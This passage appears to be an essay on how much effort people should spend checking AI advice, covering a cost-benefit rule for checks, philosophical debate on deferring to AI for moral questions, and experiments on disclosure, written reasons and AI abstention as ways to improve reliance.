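Even a check that works may not be worth the effort. A simple rule gives the most that someone should spend on one:

value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

Suppose that 5% of an AI's answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors and each missed error costs £100. Over 100 answers, the check catches four errors and saves £400, so it is worth at most £4 per answer. For someone whose time is worth £20 an hour, that is 12 minutes of checking per answer. The table shows how the result changes with the stakes, the error rate and how easy the errors are to detect.

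| Case | Error rate | Errors caught | Cost of an error | Check is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 80% | £100 | £4 |
| Low stakes | 5% | 80% | £1 | 4p |
| High stakes | 5% | 80% | £10,000 | £400 |
| More accurate AI | 1% | 80% | £100 | 80p |
| AI with a bad record | 40% | 80% | £100 | £32 |
| Errors that are hard to see | 5% | 10% | £100 | 50p |

In the last case, the check is hardly worth doing, but the advice still isn't safe, because the errors the check misses cost an average of £4.50 per answer. The user needs a better check, or should accept the advice only if it is worth more than £4.50.

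The rule can also justify a glance instead of a careful check. Suppose a glance costs 20p and catches half of the errors, while a careful check costs £3 and catches 80%. If an error costs £100, the glance saves £2.50, for a net gain of £2.30, and the careful check saves £4, for a net gain of £1. If an error costs £1,000, the net gains are £24.80 for the glance and £37 for the careful check. Accepting advice that seems good enough is therefore sensible for an unimportant email but not for a contract.

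False alarms reduce the value of checking. In the study by Park and colleagues, people flagged 16% of the explanations that had no error. If a reader wrongly rejects 16% of good answers and replacing each rejected answer costs £5, the check in the starting example is worth about £3.24 instead of £4.

The errors people catch may also be the least costly ones. Suppose that four errors out of five are obvious and cost £10 each, while the fifth is hidden and costs £460. The average error still costs £100, but a check that catches only the obvious ones is worth 40p, not £4. Security flaws in programs that otherwise run well may be hidden, costly errors of this kind.

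Errors had no consequences for participants in the laptop study, because no one was really selling a laptop. Under the rule, they had no reason to check the advice, so their light checking was reasonable in that narrow sense. But it doesn't show how carefully they would check advice about a real uncle.

### What moral deference might cost

If the uncle were real, he would suffer much of the loss from bad advice, so a seller who counted only their own losses would check too little. Including his losses in the rule can fix this. Many philosophers have a different objection, which would apply even if the advice were always right.

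In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Most people see nothing wrong with relying on the map app, but relying on the moral app seems troubling. Howell doesn't think doubts about the app's reliability explain this. Someone with amnesia who finds out what they used to call their spouse can adopt that belief again. But it seems odd for them to adopt the belief that abortion is wrong because they find out they used to hold it, even though their past self had no motive to deceive them.

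One explanation is that people who defer lack moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes this understanding as a set of abilities, including explaining in one's own words why something is right and reaching the correct conclusion in similar cases. Someone who keeps the promise to the uncle only because a chatbot recommended it may not know what to do if the uncle plans to resell the laptop online himself. Hills also argues that such a person does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told them to.

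Howell's own explanation is about character, since a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who accepts on another's word that they should help the needy may know that this is right but feel no urge to help, and may not connect the belief with anything else they believe. Needing to defer may also show that the person already lacked the right feelings. Roger Crisp has also defended pessimism about moral testimony, and Landes and colleagues cite him and Howell for the view that deference is unvirtuous. They cite Brick for the related complaint that deference is inauthentic, because the resulting view is not really one's own.

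Landes and colleagues think that these objections apply even more strongly to AI. LLMs produce likely sequences of words and have no commitment to truth or any other value, so the fact that an LLM says something is a poor reason to believe it. This doesn't matter to readers who judge the reasons for themselves, because they then rely on their own moral judgment. Landes and colleagues argue that checking that advice "seems good enough" may be fine for code but not for morality, which "requires tough calls and lost sleep."

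The objection about truth is weaker than the one about understanding. A system can be reliable without caring about the truth, as a thermometer is, and the objection weakens as AI advice improves. The objection about understanding would apply even to a perfectly reliable chatbot, because its users would still be unable to explain why they should keep their promises.

### In defence of moral advisers

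Supporters of artificial moral advisers, AI systems designed to help people make moral decisions, put more weight on the quality of the decisions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would apply the user's own principles and values more consistently and with less bias than the user could. Howell finds this kind of deference less troubling than adopting a new value on someone's word. Such deference resembles asking a priest who shares your values whether honesty or respect for your parents matters more in a particular case.

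The chatbots in the experiments did not work like this. In Study 3, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to everyone without asking what they valued, although the average participant leaned towards the altruistic one.

It is also hard to show that AI leads to better moral decisions. In one study that Landes and colleagues cite, people rated an LLM's moral advice above an expert's. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to trust the average verdict of crowd workers over the considered judgment of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Quick ratings may reflect only whether advice seems good enough, in which case they can't show whether seeming good enough is a good test.

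A track record would be better evidence, but checking whether an adviser has been right about morality seems to require already knowing the right answers, in which case you don't need the adviser. Howell discusses this puzzle and replies that you can test an adviser on questions you can judge and then rely on it for others. This is reasonable if success on the first kind of question predicts success on the second, which it may not for an AI, since the questions it finds difficult may differ from those people find difficult.

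Defenders also point out that people rely on each other's moral judgment all the time, often for good reasons. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising subtle cases. When women he knows call someone sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. If he waited until he understood, he would keep making mistakes. Hills agrees that some people do better to follow a good adviser, and thinks trusting moral testimony is less than ideal but sometimes acceptable.

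The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, people don't necessarily gain it by disregarding reliable testimony. If the seller ignored good advice about the uncle, they would have neither understanding nor knowledge. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can itself give people moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. A chatbot that explains its view and answers objections could perhaps offer such testimony, but one that only gives a recommendation could not.

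Reliance can also be partial. People who consult AI about moral questions may also consult others. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that religious people were more open to moral advice from AI, and linked this mainly to a broader tendency to seek moral guidance from several sources. In Study 3, people who read good reasons or filler still leaned towards keeping the promise after the advice. Landes and colleagues describe the persuasion they observed as "far from overriding".

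These replies seem enough to excuse someone who lets a chatbot tip the balance in a minor dilemma, but they don't excuse someone who routinely lets it settle moral questions without asking why. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai propose that artificial advisers should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them how to act.

### Did people really ignore the reasons?

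The criticism of people in these experiments holds only if they deferred to the advice without weighing the reasons given. The main evidence that they deferred is that good reasons had no clear advantage over filler or a bare recommendation, but this could also happen if people did weigh the reasons.

Participants may have already known the main reason, since both the laptop dilemma and the filler text gave the two prices. Landes and colleagues asked them whether AdviceAI had raised anything they had not considered, and the answers differed significantly between groups. But that test includes the group that read about fortune-telling squirrels, so it doesn't establish that the good reasons were new to participants.

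People may also have thought of their own reasons. Suppose a colleague tells an accountant to look at row 12 again without saying why, and the accountant finds a misplaced decimal point. The accountant didn't need an explanation, but didn't rely on the colleague's word either. Howell counts a belief as deferential only if it still depends on another person's word, not if that word merely prompted someone to find reasons for it. Similarly, a recommendation to sell the laptop might make readers think about what they could do with $100.

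This could also explain the footbridge results, because most people can think of reasons both for saving five lives and for not killing a stranger. But if people did supply their own reasons, ChatGPT's single sentence had a large effect on which reasons they favored. That should also worry critics of deference, since people may feel they have thought a question through when the adviser has largely determined their answer.

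Researchers could test this by giving people a relevant fact they could not have guessed, such as that the uncle has already bought another laptop. If adding that reason also made the recommendation no more persuasive, prior knowledge could not explain the result. Researchers could also tell people, after they had changed their answers, that a coin toss had decided what the AI recommended. People who had relied on the AI's word would then have no reason to keep their new answer, while those who had found their own reasons still would. Some people might keep it out of stubbornness, so returning to the original answer would be more informative than keeping the new one.

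## What makes people check AI advice more carefully?

A warning can easily make people reject more wrong advice by making them reject more advice of every kind. Careful checking means rejecting wrong advice while still accepting right advice. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart "discrimination", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts reliance as appropriate only when people can discriminate and act on that judgment.

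### Discrimination and general distrust

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and readers accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The table uses these invented numbers to compare a remedy that makes readers a quarter less likely to accept any answer with one that halves the number of wrong answers they accept but doesn't change how many right ones they accept.

| Effect of the remedy | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
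|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 82% |
| General distrust | 54 | 26 | 12 | 8 | 82% |
| Better discrimination | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 90% |

Distrustful readers accept 4 fewer wrong answers but also 18 fewer right ones, and the answers they accept are no more reliable than before. Counting only accepted errors would make both remedies look successful.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways to make people rely on AI advice more selectively. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some people saw a disclaimer about relying on the AI, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. These changes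 could reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they generally reduced reliance on right advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell right advice from wrong, and only on the logic questions. Because there were just two logic questions, that result may depend on which ones were chosen.

General distrust isn't always a mistake, though. If an AI is usually wrong, people should reject nearly all of its answers, and they can do that without knowing which ones are right.

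### Information about the adviser

The simplest way to warn people about a poor adviser is to publish its accuracy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 people in the US, using transcripts of a 1950s game show. In each transcript, three contestants claim to be the same person, such as a mountaineer, and two of them are lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and chose whether to submit it or their own. They earned a $3 bonus if one of their final guesses, picked at random, was right.

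GPT-4 made the AI's guesses, but the researchers selected the transcripts so that it was right about one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants learned how many it got right. Someone picking at random would be right 33% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Did people know it? | Switched to the AI's guess | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 30.1% | 25.5% |
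| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 39.8% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36.2% | 46.2% |

When people didn't know that the worst AI was right only 20% of the time, its advice lowered their accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. When they knew, their accuracy hardly changed. Bhattacharya and colleagues call this a recovery, but the informed group only avoided a loss, and the evidence for that is weaker than these changes suggest. Both groups ended up with about 25% of their answers right. The uninformed group lost more because it was 4.6 points more accurate before anyone saw the AI's guesses, and so had more right answers to lose. The difference between the two changes is significant (p = 0.03), but the test treats each person's five guesses as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain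 than it is.

Disclosing the AI's accuracy had a clearer effect on switching. People who knew the accuracy switched to the AI's guess less often than people who didn't when it was right 20% or 40% of the time, and about as often when it was right 60% of the time. Disclosure therefore helped people tell good advisers from bad ones, but it couldn't help them spot an adviser's wrong answers, because a single percentage doesn't show which answers are wrong. General distrust was the right response to the adviser with 20% accuracy, but people didn't distrust it enough and still switched to its guess 14% of the time.

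### Why a stated accuracy may work better than experience

People can use a stated accuracy without noticing any errors themselves. Anyone can understand an accuracy of "one out of five", even though most people can't tell from a transcript that an AI has picked the wrong mountaineer. In Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, students talked to an LLM that was always wrong, but they had little chance of finding out because they got no outcome feedback.

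Telling people an AI's accuracy can also correct a mistaken expectation. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked uninformed participants how many of the five guesses the AI had got right, the median answer was three, whichever AI they had seen. In the earlier example, four errors in a row only lowered a fairly firm expectation from 80% to 57%, but someone who reads that the accuracy is 20% and believes it should immediately expect 20%.

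The figure was also plainly relevant to the decision, unlike AdviceAI's suggestions about interpretive dance, because it described the same five transcripts people had in front of them. Ordinary users would never get such a precise figure. At best, they might see an average over other people's questions, which could mislead them if their own question is unusually hard. Nobody could calculate even that average for moral advice.

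People also need to know their own accuracy. Those who learned that their AI was right 60% of the time would have scored 60% by copying it, but they scored 46%. On average, they were also about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only 36% of those guesses were right, so they may have thought the AI was no more accurate than they were. Similarly, participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) read that an AI had been about 76% accurate, but seeing its answers raised their own accuracy only from 37% to 50%.

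Disclosure takes almost no time, since people need only read a sentence. Whether its effect lasts is unknown. Participants saw the figure just before they decided, and the whole experiment took about half an hour. Someone who read the same figure when they first installed an app might have forgotten it a month later. (A less human-like presentation, such as the "black box" in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, is another cheap way to change what people expect of an AI, though the evidence that it improves their choices is mixed.)

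### A reason to think

People who know that an AI is right 80% of the time still have to work out which of its answers are wrong. Showing them more of the AI's reasoning can make the advice more persuasive without helping them do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing the conclusions disagree made no difference to people's decisions.

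*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that explanations increased reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong. Citations may work better because readers can use them to check a claim. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's correct claims about data as more accurate, and its incorrect ones as less accurate, when the claims linked to the analysis behind them. But these people were asked to rate individual claims, and people may not follow the links when they aren't asked for a rating.

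Another approach is to make the reader supply the reasons. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tried this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each draft. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One of the flawed suggestions relied on a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and the fourth proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

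The main comparison involved 129 students, who all had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. Of these, 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only (65 students) | 81% | 65% |
| Decision and written reason (64 students) | 86% | 41% |

Writing reasons seems to have helped people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, because general distrust would have lowered acceptance of both. The rise from 81% to 86% in acceptance of sound suggestions could be chance, and the data are also compatible with a fall of a few points, but any such fall would be much smaller than the one for flawed suggestions. If 80% of an AI's suggestions were sound and people accepted them at these rates, writing reasons would raise the proportion of accepted suggestions that were sound from 83% to 89%.

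Making students decide on each suggestion separately was apparently not enough to make them check more carefully. Of the students who only made decisions, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of those who could accept everything at once. Both groups had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes. Among students who had to write reasons, 16% accepted everything.

### What the students wrote

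Many of the written reasons were shallow. Some students accepted the fabricated theory with comments such as "extra evidence always nice", and others repeated the AI's claims that a change would improve the flow. Even students who rejected the theory often missed what was wrong with it. Twenty-four of them objected that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Only 14 of the students who rejected it questioned whether it was true. Students might therefore have accepted a fabricated theory much more readily if it had supported their argument.

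It is unclear why writing reasons helped. It may have made students think about each suggestion, merely slowed them down, or hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that spends the same amount of time writing but doesn't judge the suggestions. Prior knowledge probably matters too, because a student who has never studied learning theories is unlikely to recognise a fake one, however long they spend on the reason.

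Writing reasons also took time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without written reasons and five minutes with them. With those three extra minutes, students kept out about one more flawed suggestion each, on average. But half of the suggestions in this experiment were flawed. If only one in ten were, and students caught flaws at the same rates, they would need about 15 minutes of writing to keep out one more.

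People may also dislike the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Tao and colleagues studied only one ungraded session, so they can't say whether the benefit lasts. Some students already gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion, which suggests that the exercise could soon become a formality. Money can also motivate people to think, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment with incentives and feedback, but users are seldom paid for catching an AI's mistakes.

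### Fewer bad answers to catch

An AI can also spare people some checking by withholding answers that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose the AI in the first table withholds 20 of its 100 answers, 12 of them wrong. It then gives 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Readers who accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones will accept about 65 right and 6 wrong. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 82% to 91%, even though the readers check no better than before. However, they have to answer the other 20 questions without help.

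This benefit would shrink if people stopped listening to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. The 455 participants each made eight decisions and could revise each one after hearing from an AI. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial, and on two of the middle decisions it displayed "No advice available". On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups in the same way.

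Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of this final advice from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. The effect differed significantly with self-rated skill (p = 0.016), but the researchers found no sign that it varied with how accurate people's first answers were.

Acceptance did increase among people who felt expert, but the experiment can't show that they became better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI never gave bad advice. Each decision had two good options and the AI always recommended one of them, so the half of the first table that covers bad advice would be empty. The researchers also withheld answers at random. This isolated people's reaction to abstention, but the remaining advice was no better as a result, and improving it is the main reason for building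 such a system.

In an exploratory analysis, abstention also improved the final answers of people who felt expert, relative to everyone else (p = 0.036). We would expect this if people simply accepted more advice that was always good. Wolczynski and colleagues also suggest that the extra acceptance was concentrated among people whose first answer was poor, where the advice could help. The effect was nearly significant for this group (p = 0.055) and not significant for people who had already chosen well (p = 0.21), but given the margins of error, the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance.

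Sometimes withholding advice may have worked by preventing fatigue. When people who felt expert had chosen badly, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment if they received it every time, but went from 61% to 67% if the AI sometimes abstained. People who felt expert also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance.

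The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and measured acceptance soon after the AI had withheld its advice, so the effect might fade with longer use, or grow if constant advice becomes more tiring. A real system would also give some wrong advice without being unsure of it, and users who had become more willing to accept its advice might accept more of these errors. Repeating the experiment with some wrong advice in the last two decisions would test this.
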